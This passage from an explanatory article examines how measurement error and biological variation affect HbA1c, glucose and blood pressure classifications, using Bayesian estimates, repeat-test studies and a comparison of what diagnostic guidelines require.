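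Different methods can still give systematically different HbA1c results for the same blood. In the College of American Pathologists' *2021 hemoglobin a1c results* (2021), one sample had a true value of 6.84%, but the average result ranged from 6.6% with one method to 7.03% with another. Someone who changes clinics could therefore see their HbA1c rise or fall by a few tenths of a percentage point with no change in their glucose.

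A biased instrument can affect many people if it is widely used. *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026) describes how results from a Trinity Biotech HbA1c test in Britain shifted upwards, leading to an estimated 50,000 to 55,000 misdiagnoses. Repeating the HbA1c test on the same kind of instrument could easily have reproduced the error, whereas a glucose test would not have been affected.

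### Conditions that distort HbA1c

Some HbA1c errors come from how long red cells live. Cells that die early have less time to collect glucose, so HbA1c comes out too low for the person's glucose level. It comes out too high when the cells survive longer than usual. The table below draws on the two American guidelines. For transfusion and kidney failure, it shows the usual direction of the error, but individual patients can differ.

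| Condition | Effect on HbA1c | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recent blood loss or haemolytic anaemia | Too low | The remaining red cells are younger on average |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia | Too high | Probably because the body makes fewer new cells |
| Blood transfusion | Usually too low | Part of the result reflects the donor's cells |
| Kidney failure, dialysis or erythropoietin treatment | Usually too low | Cells die sooner, and erythropoietin adds young ones |
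| Pregnancy | Too low | The body replaces red cells faster |
| One copy of a haemoglobin variant, as in sickle cell trait | Too high, too low or none | Some laboratory methods misread the variant |
| Two variant copies, as in sickle cell disease | No valid result | The blood contains no normal adult haemoglobin to measure |
| G6PD deficiency | Too low, often by 0.7 to 0.9 points | Red cells die sooner |

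G6PD deficiency deserves particular attention because it is common in some populations and most people who have it don't know. G6PD (glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase) is an enzyme that protects red cells from chemical damage. Its gene is on the X chromosome, so men need only one altered copy to have the deficiency. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* reports that one variant, carried by 11% of Black Americans, lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 points in affected men and 0.7 points in women with two copies. Without the variant, an affected man whose HbA1c is 5.7%, the bottom of the prediabetes range, might have had 6.5%, the cutoff for diabetes, at the same glucose level.

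British data suggest a slightly larger effect. *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent* reports that HbA1c averaged 0.9 points lower in men with a variant that causes the deficiency, while their average glucose was almost the same as other men's. It estimates that about one in seven Black men and one in 63 Asian men in the UK carry such a variant, but that doctors have recognised the deficiency in fewer than one in 50 of those affected. Male carriers were also about four years older when diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, although the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 7.7 years.

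In *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a study of Africans living in America, the highest HbA1c among participants with G6PD deficiency was 5.6%. Some of them had abnormal glucose tolerance results, a few in the diabetes range, and HbA1c alone would have missed all of these results. *Quantifying the effect of glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on glycated hemoglobin values* found a larger effect in children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes, an average reduction of 1.3 points. Their HbA1c was probably higher to begin with, so the same proportional reduction would remove more points.

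Red-cell lifespan also varies among people with no blood disorder. Sacks and colleagues cite estimates of red-cell half-life ranging from about 48 to 68 days. If attached glucose builds up in proportion to a cell's age, someone whose cells are 10% younger than average would have an HbA1c of 43 mmol/mol (6.1%) when a person with the same glucose and cells of average age had 48 mmol/mol (6.5%). This rough calculation suggests that a healthy person's HbA1c can be persistently off by more than the laboratory's random error.

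On average, Black Americans have an HbA1c about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than White Americans. Part of this difference seems to reflect higher glucose, because tests that measure glucose attached to other blood proteins show a difference too. But in one study of people with type 1 diabetes, HbA1c was about 0.4 percentage points higher in Black participants than in White participants with the same average glucose. The American Diabetes Association's committee warns against using race as a stand-in for genetic differences that researchers don't yet understand. A group average would also be a poor basis for correcting one person's result.

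### Combining the two kinds of variation

An instrument's random error has nothing to do with how someone's glucose happens to be that morning. The two kinds of variation are therefore independent, and their variances add:

total CV = √(biological CV² + analytical CV²)

*Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2017) simulated repeated tests using a biological CV of 5.7% and an analytical CV of 2.5% for fasting glucose. For HbA1c, it used a biological CV of 1.8% and an analytical CV of 2%. The total CV for glucose is √(32.5 + 6.3), or 6.2%, which is about 8 mg/dL at 126 mg/dL. The total for HbA1c is √(3.2 + 4), or 2.7%, which is about 0.17 percentage points at 6.5%. The table also includes the paper's higher analytical CV for HbA1c and shows how the totals change with the newer European estimates of biological variation.

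| Test | Biological CV | Analytical CV | Total CV | Standard deviation at the diabetes cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose, Chai | 5.7% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.8 mg/dL |
| Fasting glucose, European estimate | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 7.0 mg/dL |
| HbA1c, Chai, better laboratory method | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.17 points |
| HbA1c, Chai, less precise method | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 0.26 points |
| HbA1c, European estimate | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.15 points |

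The newer estimates make only a modest difference. Using 5.0% instead of 5.7% for glucose changes the standard deviation by less than 1 mg/dL. The higher figure may also count some laboratory scatter twice, because it matches the result of the American survey that compared two samples from each person, and each measurement would have had its own analytical error. Leaving out the extra 2.5% for laboratory scatter would give a standard deviation of 7.2 mg/dL, so any double counting has little effect.

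For HbA1c, the analytical CV matters more than the biological CV. The previous American guideline recommended a limit of 3.5% for the analytical CV between laboratories. Sacks and colleagues lowered it to 2.5% and note that many methods now achieve less than 2%. A standard deviation of 0.17 points is therefore reasonable for a good laboratory today, and 0.26 is pessimistic.

The formula squares each CV, so the larger one accounts for most of the total variation. Eliminating a laboratory's random error would reduce the standard deviation for fasting glucose only from 7.8 to 7.2 mg/dL, but would reduce it for HbA1c from 0.17 to 0.12 percentage points. Retesting on another morning therefore improves a fasting glucose estimate more than using a more precise laboratory does, while a more precise laboratory can noticeably improve an HbA1c result.

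HbA1c's smaller CV also exaggerates its advantage, because its cutoffs are proportionally closer together. The prediabetes range for fasting glucose is 26 mg/dL wide, or about 3.3 standard deviations. The HbA1c range, from 5.7% up to 6.5%, is 0.8 percentage points wide, which is about 4.6 standard deviations with the more precise method but only 3.1 with the less precise one.

These calculations are easy to misread when a range appears beside a percentage. In their glucose example, Sacks and colleagues combine 5.7% and 3% and write the result as 126 mg/dL ± 6.4%, with a range of 110 to 142. The 6.4% is one standard deviation, but the range is the usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard deviations on each side of 126.

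### Much larger estimates from ordinary care

Two studies from the University of Birmingham seem to suggest that HbA1c is far less reliable than this. The first, *Within-subject variation of HbA1c* (Gough, Sitch and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 111 studies that measured people repeatedly. The median CV was 1.7% in healthy people, in line with the figures above, but about 8% in people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The review excluded studies that compared results before and after an intervention, but some of the 8% is probably still real change, because diabetes can progress and people can change their diet or medicines between tests.

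The second study, *Within-individual variation of HbA1c measurements in primary care* (Gough, Marshall and Sitch, 2025), found a much higher overall CV of 20% in the records of 587,023 patients in British general practice who had at least four HbA1c results. The CV was 9.1% in people without diabetes, 18% in those with prediabetes and 19.4% in those with type 2 diabetes. Among patients whose first result was between 48 and 53 mmol/mol (6.5% to 7%), about one in four had a second result at least 5.5 mmol/mol lower, enough to put it below the diabetes cutoff.

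The data can't support the paper's claim that these later results were due to chance, because each patient's first and last results were typically five years apart. In that time, many people developed diabetes, started or changed treatment, or gained or lost weight. A patient whose HbA1c falls from 50 to 43 mmol/mol after starting metformin has been treated successfully, and the fall isn't necessarily a measurement error. The overall CV also includes the long-term rise in HbA1c as people developed diabetes.

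The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall could be noise. A standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points is about 1.9 mmol/mol, so the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 2.7 mmol/mol. A drop of 5.5 mmol/mol or more would then happen by chance about 2% of the time, or about 8% with the less precise laboratory method. Regression to the mean would raise both figures somewhat, because the analysis starts with people whose first result was high, but probably not close to 26%.

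Units account for part of the remaining gap. The 2025 paper notes that CVs in percentages and in mmol/mol are not interchangeable, yet it describes its CV of 9.1% for people without diabetes, calculated in mmol/mol, as more than five times higher than the earlier review's 1.7%, calculated in percentages. At these patients' average of 38 mmol/mol, a CV of 9.1% is a standard deviation of 3.5 mmol/mol, or 0.32 percentage points. Their average in percentages is about 5.65%, so the equivalent CV is 5.6%, a little over three times the review's figure.

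For people who don't have diabetes, treatment is a less convincing explanation of the threefold difference. Slow changes over the years don't fully explain it either, because in this group the CV was higher when tests were closer together. Gough and colleagues suggest that doctors order more tests for patients whose condition is less stable. The study also included only people with at least four results, whose median age was 70, and their laboratories may have changed instruments between tests. For someone without diabetes who repeats the test within a few weeks, 0.32 points is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the standard deviation than as a typical one.

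## How often one reading falls on the wrong side of a cutoff

If a single systolic reading has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, roughly the figure for clinic visits in routine care, someone whose usual pressure is 126 will get a reading at or above the American cutoff of 130 34% of the time, and someone whose usual pressure is 137 will get one below the cutoff 24% of the time.

These percentages assume that we know a person's usual level, which nobody observes. The pharmacy customer has a reading of 132 and wants to estimate their usual level from it. That estimate depends on how common each usual level is, as well as how much readings vary. If few people had usual levels above 130, most readings of 132 would come from people whose usual levels were below the cutoff but who happened to get a high reading.

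### From the reading back to the usual level

The standard model makes two assumptions. Usual levels in the population follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and one person's readings follow a bell curve around that person's usual level with standard deviation σ. After a reading x, the person's possible usual levels also follow a bell curve:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

best estimate of the usual level = μ + w × (x − μ)

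standard deviation around that estimate = σ × √w

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the estimate moves from the population average towards the reading. With no scatter, w would be 1 and the reading would be the usual level. The more readings scatter, the closer the estimate stays to the population average.

Suppose the population mean is 125 mmHg, the standard deviation between people is 15 and the standard deviation within a person is 10. Then w is 225/325, or 0.69. A reading of 132 is 7 mmHg above the population mean, so the best estimate of the customer's usual systolic pressure is 125 + 0.69 × 7, or 129.8, with a standard deviation of 8.3. There is a 49% chance that the usual pressure is at or above the cutoff of 130, and a 95% chance that it is between about 114 and 146.

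These inputs are round numbers, but they resemble real data. *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England* (Castanon, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,467 adults aged 40 or over who reported no diagnosis of hypertension. Their measured systolic pressure averaged 125 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 17, compared with √(15² + 10²), or about 18, for single readings in the model.

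With the same inputs, other readings give these results:

| Systolic reading (mmHg) | American range for that number | Best estimate of usual level | Chance that usual level is 130 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Elevated | 121.5 | 15% |
| 128 | Elevated | 127.1 | 36% |
| 130 | Stage 1 | 128.5 | 43% |
| 132 | Stage 1 | 129.8 | 49% |
| 139 | Stage 1 | 134.7 | 71% |
| 150 | Stage 2 | 142.3 | 93% |

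Readings of 128 and 132 are nearly the same evidence, although the first is classed as "elevated" and the second as "stage 1 hypertension". Readings in the same category can differ more. Within stage 1, the chance rises from 43% at a reading of 130 to 71% at 139. A model that reports only the category therefore leaves out much of the information in the reading.

The table covers only systolic pressure. The customer's diastolic reading of 78 is also close to its cutoff, so the chance that their usual systolic or diastolic pressure is in the hypertension range is somewhat higher than 49%.

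Averaging readings from separate occasions shrinks σ. If four readings on different days average 132, the standard deviation of that average is 5 mmHg, w rises to 0.9, and the chance that the usual level is at least 130 becomes 61%. If they average 128, the chance is 31%. The difference between the two chances is now 30 percentage points, up from 13 with single readings, but neither result is close to certain. With an average of 132, it would take about 44 occasions to reach 90%. Few people would want to measure that often, and since risk rises smoothly through the 130s, a person whose usual level is 131 is at only slightly higher risk than one at 129.

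In this example population, 18% of people would get a single reading on the wrong side of 130. About 10% would read 130 or more when their usual level is below 130, and about 8% would read below 130 when their usual level is at or above it. Of all readings at or above 130, 26% would come from people whose usual level is below 130.

A single reading beyond a cutoff is more likely to mislead when the cutoff is further from the population average, because fewer people have usual levels beyond it. Perry and Miller (1992), in *Difficulties in diagnosing hypertension*, used a similar statistical model for a diastolic cutoff of 95 mmHg. They estimated that only one-third to two-thirds of people with a single reading above 95 have an average that high. In a general population, a single measurement would also miss one-third of those who are usually in the hypertensive range.

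### Who is being measured

The population average in the formula should be the average for people like the person being measured. Suppose young adults have a mean of 115 mmHg and a standard deviation between people of 10. A reading of 132 then gives only an 18% chance that the person's usual level is 130 or more. For an older group with a mean of 135 and a standard deviation of 15, the same reading gives a 64% chance. These inputs are again illustrative, but a higher group average clearly makes a usual level above the cutoff more likely. A chatbot given only the reading has no way to choose which group's average to use.

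Marshall (2004), in *When measurements are misleading*, used data on 13,284 people to estimate how many people in England who appeared to need treatment really did, under rules that combined blood pressure with the risk of heart disease. Marshall simulated a measurement error for each person, based on a coefficient of variation of 9.9% for a single systolic measurement, reduced to 5.7% because British guidance at the time based treatment on the average of three. Among those who appeared to need treatment, 29% of people under 35 really did, compared with between 86% and 94% of men over 45.

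Measurement was equally noisy in both groups. The results differ because fewer than 1% of people under 35 truly qualified for treatment, compared with 17% to 45% of the older men. The estimate for people under 35 is rough because it is based on only 55 people who appeared to qualify, but even the upper end of its confidence interval is 41%.

A person's own history can take the place of the population average. If someone's usual level was well established last spring, a new reading has to be weighed against how far that level is likely to have moved since. Rose, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?*, modelled this with data from 582 British patients on stable treatment, who measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for a week each month. For a patient who starts with a true home systolic pressure of 130, they estimated the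 chance of later getting a result at or above the British home threshold of 135:

| Time since the starting measurement | Result at or above 135 | Share of those results that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | Nearly all |
| 6 months | 18% | About three-quarters |
| 12 months | 26% | About one-third |

True blood pressure hardly changes in three months, so if a result crosses the cutoff in that time, the change is almost always noise, even though each result combines a week of readings. Rose and colleagues conclude that yearly checks are probably enough for people whose blood pressure is under control and whose medicines haven't changed.

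### Regression to the mean

The same formula explains why extreme readings tend to be followed by less extreme ones. After a reading of 150, the best estimate of the usual level is 142. The next reading is as likely to be above the usual level as below it, so it will also be 142 on average. A person who gives up salt between the two measurements will probably see a drop of about 8 mmHg and may credit the diet for all of it, but the model predicts the same drop for someone who changed nothing. Low readings rise in the same way, so a reading of 110 is followed by one of about 115 on average.

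According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Francis Galton first described the effect more than a century ago, when he found that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, and short parents have children who are taller. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only people whose first value was extreme. In the model, a fraction 1 − w of the distance from the average disappears. That fraction is 31% with the inputs above, and it would be half if readings varied as much within a person as usual levels do between people.

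A repeat reading tends to be closer to the average for the person's own group, whether or not that average is healthy. In the older group, which has a mean of 135, someone with a first reading of 132 will on average have a slightly higher reading next time.

The formula also assumes that the person would have reported the reading whatever its value. If someone with a usual level of 120 measures on five different days and asks a chatbot about the highest reading, that reading will be 132 on average. The other four will be much lower on average.

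Errors spread readings out, so surveys that measure people on one occasion tend to overcount those above a high cutoff. Castanon and colleagues corrected for this with an algorithm that predicts a person's daytime pressure outside the clinic from three readings, age, sex and other characteristics. The share of adults at or above 135/85 fell from 27.7% to 21.8%, even though the average predicted systolic pressure was about 3 mmHg higher than the measured average. The share fell because the predictions were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg instead of 17. The correction may be too large, because predictions vary less than the quantities they predict. Counting predictions above a high cutoff will therefore miss some people whose true pressure is above it.

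### Two positive results

Guidelines require two abnormal results for most diagnoses of diabetes. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the chance that both results are abnormal is the square of the chance that one is. A person whose usual level is exactly at the cutoff has a 50% chance of an abnormal result on each test, and so a 25% chance of two. The table gives distances from the cutoff in standard deviations of a single result. One standard deviation is about 8 mg/dL for fasting glucose and 0.17 percentage points for HbA1c from a good laboratory.

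| Usual level | One result at or above cutoff | Two results both at or above cutoff | Average of two at or above cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SDs below | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| One SD below | 16% | 2.5% | 8% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One SD above | 84% | 71% | 92% |
| Two SDs above | 98% | 95% | 99.8% |

Requiring two positive results protects people below the cutoff very well from a false diagnosis, but it misses more people above it. It effectively raises the cutoff, because a person has an even chance of testing positive twice only if their usual level is 0.54 standard deviations above the official cutoff, or about 130 mg/dL for fasting glucose and 6.6% for HbA1c.

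Averaging treats both sides of the cutoff evenly and uses more information than the two-positives rule, which is based only on which side each result falls. HbA1c results of 6.4% and 6.9% average 6.65%, which suggests a usual level above 6.5%, but they fail the two-positives rule because one is 0.1 percentage points below the cutoff. The rule is easier to apply, though, and a committee may want its caution when a wrong diagnosis would be hard to undo.

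Another option is to base the number of measurements on the results, so that a person far from the cutoff can stop early and one close to it continues. Perry and Miller calculated that such a rule for diastolic pressure would need an average of 3.8 visits per person. It would identify 95% of people with hypertension, and 2.5% of those it identified would have a usual diastolic pressure below 90.

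These calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose a laboratory's instrument reads HbA1c 0.17 percentage points too high. Someone whose usual level is 6.33%, one standard deviation below the cutoff, would get results centred on 6.5% and reach the cutoff on both tests 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. Averaging two results protects no better, because the chance that the average reaches the cutoff rises from 8% to 50%.

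Bias in the other direction can make a diagnosis by HbA1c almost impossible. A man with G6PD deficiency might get an HbA1c of 6.2% at a glucose level that would give most people 7.0%. Two HbA1c tests would both reach the 6.5% cutoff for diabetes less than once in 500 attempts. A glucose test would not have this bias.

Two blood pressure readings taken minutes apart also share much of their error. If the total error has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and the part that changes from minute to minute has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, a person whose usual level is exactly at the cutoff gets two high readings in one visit 41% of the time, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. For a person whose usual level is 120 mmHg, the chance that both readings are at or above 130 is about 10%, four times what it would be with independent errors.

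### A simulation of repeated tests

Chai and colleagues simulated repeat tests for 3,326 people in Singapore with no history of diabetes. They took each person's result from a national health survey as the true level and generated 10,000 new results around it. The table shows how often the new results stayed in the original category under the American criteria, using the less precise laboratory method for HbA1c.

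| Test | Original category | One new result | Average of three new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | Normal | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Fasting glucose | Prediabetes | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Fasting glucose | Diabetes | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Two-hour glucose | Normal | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Two-hour glucose | Prediabetes | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| Two-hour glucose | Diabetes | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| HbA1c | Normal | 81.3% | 88.1% |
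| HbA1c | Prediabetes | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| HbA1c | Diabetes | 87.1% | 92.0% |

Prediabetes is the least stable category on every test because a result can cross a cutoff in either direction, while normal and diabetes each border only one. A more precise laboratory raises the figure for HbA1c prediabetes from 73.7% to 80.6%, nearly as much as averaging three results from the less precise laboratory.

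Small error rates among healthy people can also produce many wrong labels. Only 8.5% of people with normal fasting glucose moved into the prediabetes range, but so many people had normal glucose that this 8.5% would have enlarged the prediabetes group by almost a third.

The paper's text recommends a best-of-three vote over averaging for HbA1c prediabetes, but in its results averaging did better, keeping 84.0% of people in the right category against 80.8% for the vote. Bias caused more misclassification than random error. When Chai and colleagues made every glucose result 7% too high, a bias within the range they found between laboratories, 29.4% of people with normal fasting glucose moved into the prediabetes range.

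The simulation treats each survey result as the person's true level, although each was a single measurement with its own error. This leaves out regression to the mean. The simulated repeats scatter evenly around each person's first result, while real repeats should tend to fall closer to the average. Results from people who took the tests twice show how large this effect is.

### Repeat tests in Norfolk

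Sampson, Elwell-Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Discordance in glycemic categories and regression to normality at baseline*, measured fasting glucose and HbA1c in 10,000 people at high risk of diabetes in the east of England to screen them for a prevention trial. Most of those with a raised result repeated both tests after a median of 40 days, before receiving any help with diet or exercise from the trial.

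Of the people with an HbA1c between 42 and 47 mmol/mol (6.0% to 6.4%, the British range for high risk), 21.3% had a normal result on the second test. Of those with fasting glucose between 6.1 and 6.9 mmol/L, 36.1% fell below 6.1, but only 7.8% fell below 5.6, where the American prediabetes range begins. Under American criteria, most of this glucose group would therefore still have had a result in the prediabetes or diabetes range.

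The Singapore simulation also included these narrower ranges, so the two studies are directly comparable. The simulated HbA1c figures here are for the more precise laboratory method.

| First result | Outcome of repeat | Simulation | Norfolk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose 6.1–6.9 mmol/L | Lower range | 27.2% | 36.1% |
| Fasting glucose 6.1–6.9 mmol/L | Diabetes range | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Fasting glucose 7.0 mmol/L or more | Still in diabetes range | 89.5% | 61.0% |
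| HbA1c 42–47 mmol/mol | Normal | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| HbA1c 42–47 mmol/mol | Diabetes range | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| HbA1c 48 mmol/mol or more | Still in diabetes range | 89.7% | 78.9% |

The simulation greatly overestimated the reliability of results in the diabetes range, especially for fasting glucose. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because many high results include upward errors and glucose varies more from test to test than HbA1c does, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The Norfolk participants knew that their first result was high, and some may have changed what they ate in the following weeks. More of them may also have started close to the cutoff than the people in Singapore did.

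The share of participants who returned to normal depended strongly on how close their first HbA1c was to the cutoff. Sampson and colleagues report this share for each starting HbA1c, so we can test the normal-distribution model more closely. Participants whose first HbA1c was below the diabetes range had a mean of about 39 mmol/mol and a standard deviation of about 3.6. The last two columns show the model's predictions from those figures, each assuming a different amount of scatter in a single result.

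| First HbA1c (mmol/mol) | Normal on repeat, observed | Predicted, scatter of 1.9 mmol/mol | Predicted, scatter of 1.2 mmol/mol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40.5% | 55% | 46% |
| 43 | 29.4% | 44% | 26% |
| 44 | 13.7% | 33% | 12% |
| 45 | 6.6% | 23% | 4% |
| 46 | 6.1% | 15% | 1% |
| 47 | 1.1% | 9% | Below 1% |

A scatter of 1.9 mmol/mol (0.17 percentage points), expected when results come from different good laboratories, predicts far too many changes. A scatter of 1.2 mmol/mol (0.11 points) fits much better. That value was chosen to fit, so only the pattern down the column counts as a test. It is still believable, because every sample in the trial went to the same laboratory, which removes the differences between laboratories.

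The model fits worst at 46, where more people returned to normal than a bell curve predicts. Occasional large errors or real changes over the 40 days could explain the excess.

Fasting glucose helped predict the second HbA1c. Among people whose first HbA1c was 42 mmol/mol, 57% returned to normal if their fasting glucose was between 4.5 and 4.9 mmol/L, but only 17% did if it was between 6.1 and 6.9. Fasting glucose changed the estimate of the second HbA1c much as a different population average would.

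### Repeat blood pressure readings

Schechter and Adler (1988), in *Bayesian Analysis of Diastolic Blood Pressure Measurement*, tested the same normal model on blood pressure. In their primary care clinic, w for a single diastolic reading was only 0.41, so a reading 10 mmHg above the clinic's average suggested a usual level about 4 mmHg above it. Even when two readings averaged above 90 mmHg, the chance that the patient's usual diastolic pressure was above 90 was 52%. They then used the model to predict what share of people in a large American hypertension programme would count as abnormal under one rule and normal under a later one. The prediction was 36.3% and the observed figure was 34.7%, good agreement for a model fitted to patients elsewhere.

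Blood pressure readings often cross the cutoff even within a single visit. Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol-Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, analysed three readings from each of 9,275 adults in a Bangladeshi survey from 2009–2010. The first reading was at or above 140/90 in 1,949 adults, and 22.1% of them fell below that cutoff on the average of their second and third readings. Only 1.2% of those whose first reading was below the cutoff had an average at or above it.

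| First reading's distance above 140/90 | Below 140/90 on the later average |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 mmHg | 46.3% |
| 5 to less than 10 mmHg | 11.3% |
| 10 to less than 20 mmHg | 1.6% |
| 20 mmHg or more | 0.4% |

The average systolic pressure fell by only 1.2 mmHg between the first reading and the later two, and the readings scored 0.96 out of 1 on the usual statistical measure of reliability. That score is high because readings varied far more between people in the survey than within each person. It is therefore little help in judging whether someone who reads 3 mmHg above the cutoff would be above it on another reading.

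Mamun and colleagues warn that 22.1% is not an error rate, because the later average isn't the person's true level. Regression to the mean alone would produce some of the fall. Anything unusual about that day also affected all three readings, so a repeat on another day would have reclassified more people, including many whose first reading was further from the cutoff.

The same readings can fall in different categories depending on how they are combined. Suppose someone's systolic readings are 134, 130 and 126, with a diastolic pressure of 78 each time. The average of all three is 130, in the American stage 1 range, but the average of the last two is 128, in the elevated range. Guidelines differ on which average to use.

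Lin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Blood Pressure Classification Using 7 Blood Pressure Estimation Protocols*, applied seven such rules to readings from 62,647 adults in Taiwan. Pharmacists had measured each person's blood pressure three times after five minutes of rest. At least two rules gave different results for 26.2% of people using the four American categories, and for 31.6% using a European scale with six grades. Depending on the rule, 22.3% to 26.2% of people were at or above 140/90, and 52.4% to 59.4% were at or above 130/80. The highest figure at 130/80 came from a British rule that accepts the first reading if it is below 140/90, so it wasn't meant for the lower cutoff.

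Lin and colleagues favour their own rule, which averages the two readings with the lowest systolic pressure, because they consider it less likely to overestimate. It gave the lowest average, 124.9 mmHg against 126.9 for all three readings. But discarding the highest of three readings lowers the average even if they differ only by chance. The second and third readings in Taiwan differed by 4.4 mmHg on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 mmHg. With that much variation, discarding the highest reading would lower the average by about 1.7 mmHg through chance alone. Most of the 2 mmHg difference could therefore come from discarding the highest reading, and without a reference measurement we can't tell from the study whether the lower figure is closer to anyone's usual level.

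## What guidelines require before a diagnosis

The pharmacy customer now has a blood pressure reading of 132/78, a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 6.5%. The two blood results together are enough to diagnose diabetes under the American Diabetes Association's rules, even though both came from one visit and each is exactly at its cutoff. The blood pressure reading is not enough to diagnose hypertension under any of the main guidelines.

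### Two results for diabetes

*Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* requires two results in the diabetes range to diagnose anyone without clear signs of high glucose. The results can come from two different tests, such as HbA1c and fasting glucose, done at the same time or on different days, or from the same test on two occasions. If the person has to come back for the second test, it should happen promptly, though the paper gives no deadline. In the paper's example, an HbA1c of 7.0% followed by one of 6.8% confirms diabetes because both results are above the 6.5% cutoff.

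When two different tests disagree, the clinician considers whether something such as anaemia could have distorted the result above its cutoff, then repeats that test and bases the diagnosis on the repeat. Suppose someone has an HbA1c of 6.7% and a fasting glucose of 118 mg/dL. If a second HbA1c is 6.6%, the person has diabetes, even though their fasting glucose is below the cutoff of 126 mg/dL. If the second HbA1c is 6.3%, they don't have a diagnosis.

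Repeating only the high test when two different tests disagree makes the rule less strict than it looks. Suppose a person's usual HbA1c and fasting glucose are both one standard deviation below their cutoffs, and the errors are independent. Taking one test twice would produce two high results 2.5% of the time. Taking both tests, and repeating the high one if they disagree, would lead to a diagnosis 6.8% of the time. For someone exactly at both cutoffs, the chance rises from 25% to 50%, and for someone one standard deviation above both, from 71% to 93%. Starting with two tests therefore finds more of the people who have diabetes but also wrongly diagnoses more of those who don't.

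Two different tests do give better protection against bias, since a faulty HbA1c instrument has no effect on fasting glucose.

For results close to the cutoff, the committee tells clinicians to explain the symptoms of high glucose and to repeat the test in three to six months. It doesn't define "close" or say whether it means above or below the cutoff. The customer's results are about as close as possible, yet they also satisfy the two-result rule. The most sensible reading is probably that two results in the diabetes range are enough for a diagnosis, and that the later retest is for people who narrowly miss that requirement, such as someone with an HbA1c of 6.6% and then 6.4%.

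In its 2011 advice on HbA1c, the World Health Organization similarly requires a second HbA1c or glucose result in the diabetes range for a person without symptoms. It adds that an HbA1c below 6.5% doesn't rule out diabetes, because a glucose test may still detect it. In its 2012 guidance on preventing type 2 diabetes, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, also called for a second blood test for people without symptoms.

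### The missing rule for prediabetes

The American committee states its two-result requirement in a footnote to its table of criteria for diabetes. Its table for prediabetes has no such footnote, and its instructions on confirmation cover only diabetes. Taken literally, the criteria allow a diagnosis of prediabetes from one HbA1c of 5.7% or one fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American clinicians on screening, recommended in 2021 that clinicians confirm prediabetes, as well as diabetes, with a repeat test before starting any intervention. NICE's 2012 guidance describes people with an HbA1c of 42 to 47 mmol/mol (6.0% to 6.4%) as being at high risk. It recommends offering them a programme of lifestyle changes and a blood test at least once a year, but doesn't require a second test first. The World Health Organization has no HbA1c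 range for prediabetes, and its equivalent range for fasting glucose starts at 110 mg/dL (6.1 mmol/L) instead of 100 mg/dL.

The American diabetes committee does not call for a second test to confirm prediabetes, although the Singapore simulation and the Norfolk repeat tests both suggest that people are more likely to leave this category on a second test than any other.

The omission is defensible because prediabetes is a marker of risk, and the committee notes that the risk is continuous and extends below the bottom of the range. Someone who gets 5.7% and then 5.6% has much the same risk as someone who gets those results in the opposite order, and advice about diet and exercise would be sensible for both. But if the category matters so little near the cutoff, there is also little reason to tell someone they "have" prediabetes on the basis of one result.

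The evidence that diabetes can be prevented is also weaker for many people with prediabetes. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* reports that prevention programmes have worked mainly in people with a raised two-hour glucose, and not in people whose only qualifying result was an HbA1c or a fasting glucose.

### Repeated readings for hypertension

In the 2025 American guideline on blood pressure, Jones and colleagues write that "a single reading is inadequate for clinical decision-making". Their blood pressure categories apply to an average of at least two careful readings taken on at least two occasions. To confirm suspected hypertension, they recommend measurements outside the clinic, either at home or with a 24-hour monitor.

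A later recommendation in the same guideline is weaker. For untreated people whose clinic pressure is at least 130/80 but below 160/100, Jones and colleagues call it "reasonable" to rule out white-coat hypertension with readings taken outside the clinic before making a diagnosis. Both recommendations favor outside readings, but a clinician who skips them could find some support in the second. At 160/100 or above, white-coat hypertension is uncommon, and the guideline recommends prompt treatment.

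The other guidelines start at a higher clinic pressure and differ in how firmly they insist on measurements elsewhere:

| Guideline | Clinic pressure that suggests hypertension | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| American, 2025 | Average of 130/80 or more | Home or ambulatory readings |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | 140/90 or more | Preferably home or ambulatory readings, otherwise repeated clinic visits |
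| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | 140/90 or more | At least two clinic visits, with outside readings encouraged |
| NICE, 2019 | 140/90 or more | Ambulatory readings, or home readings if these are unsuitable |

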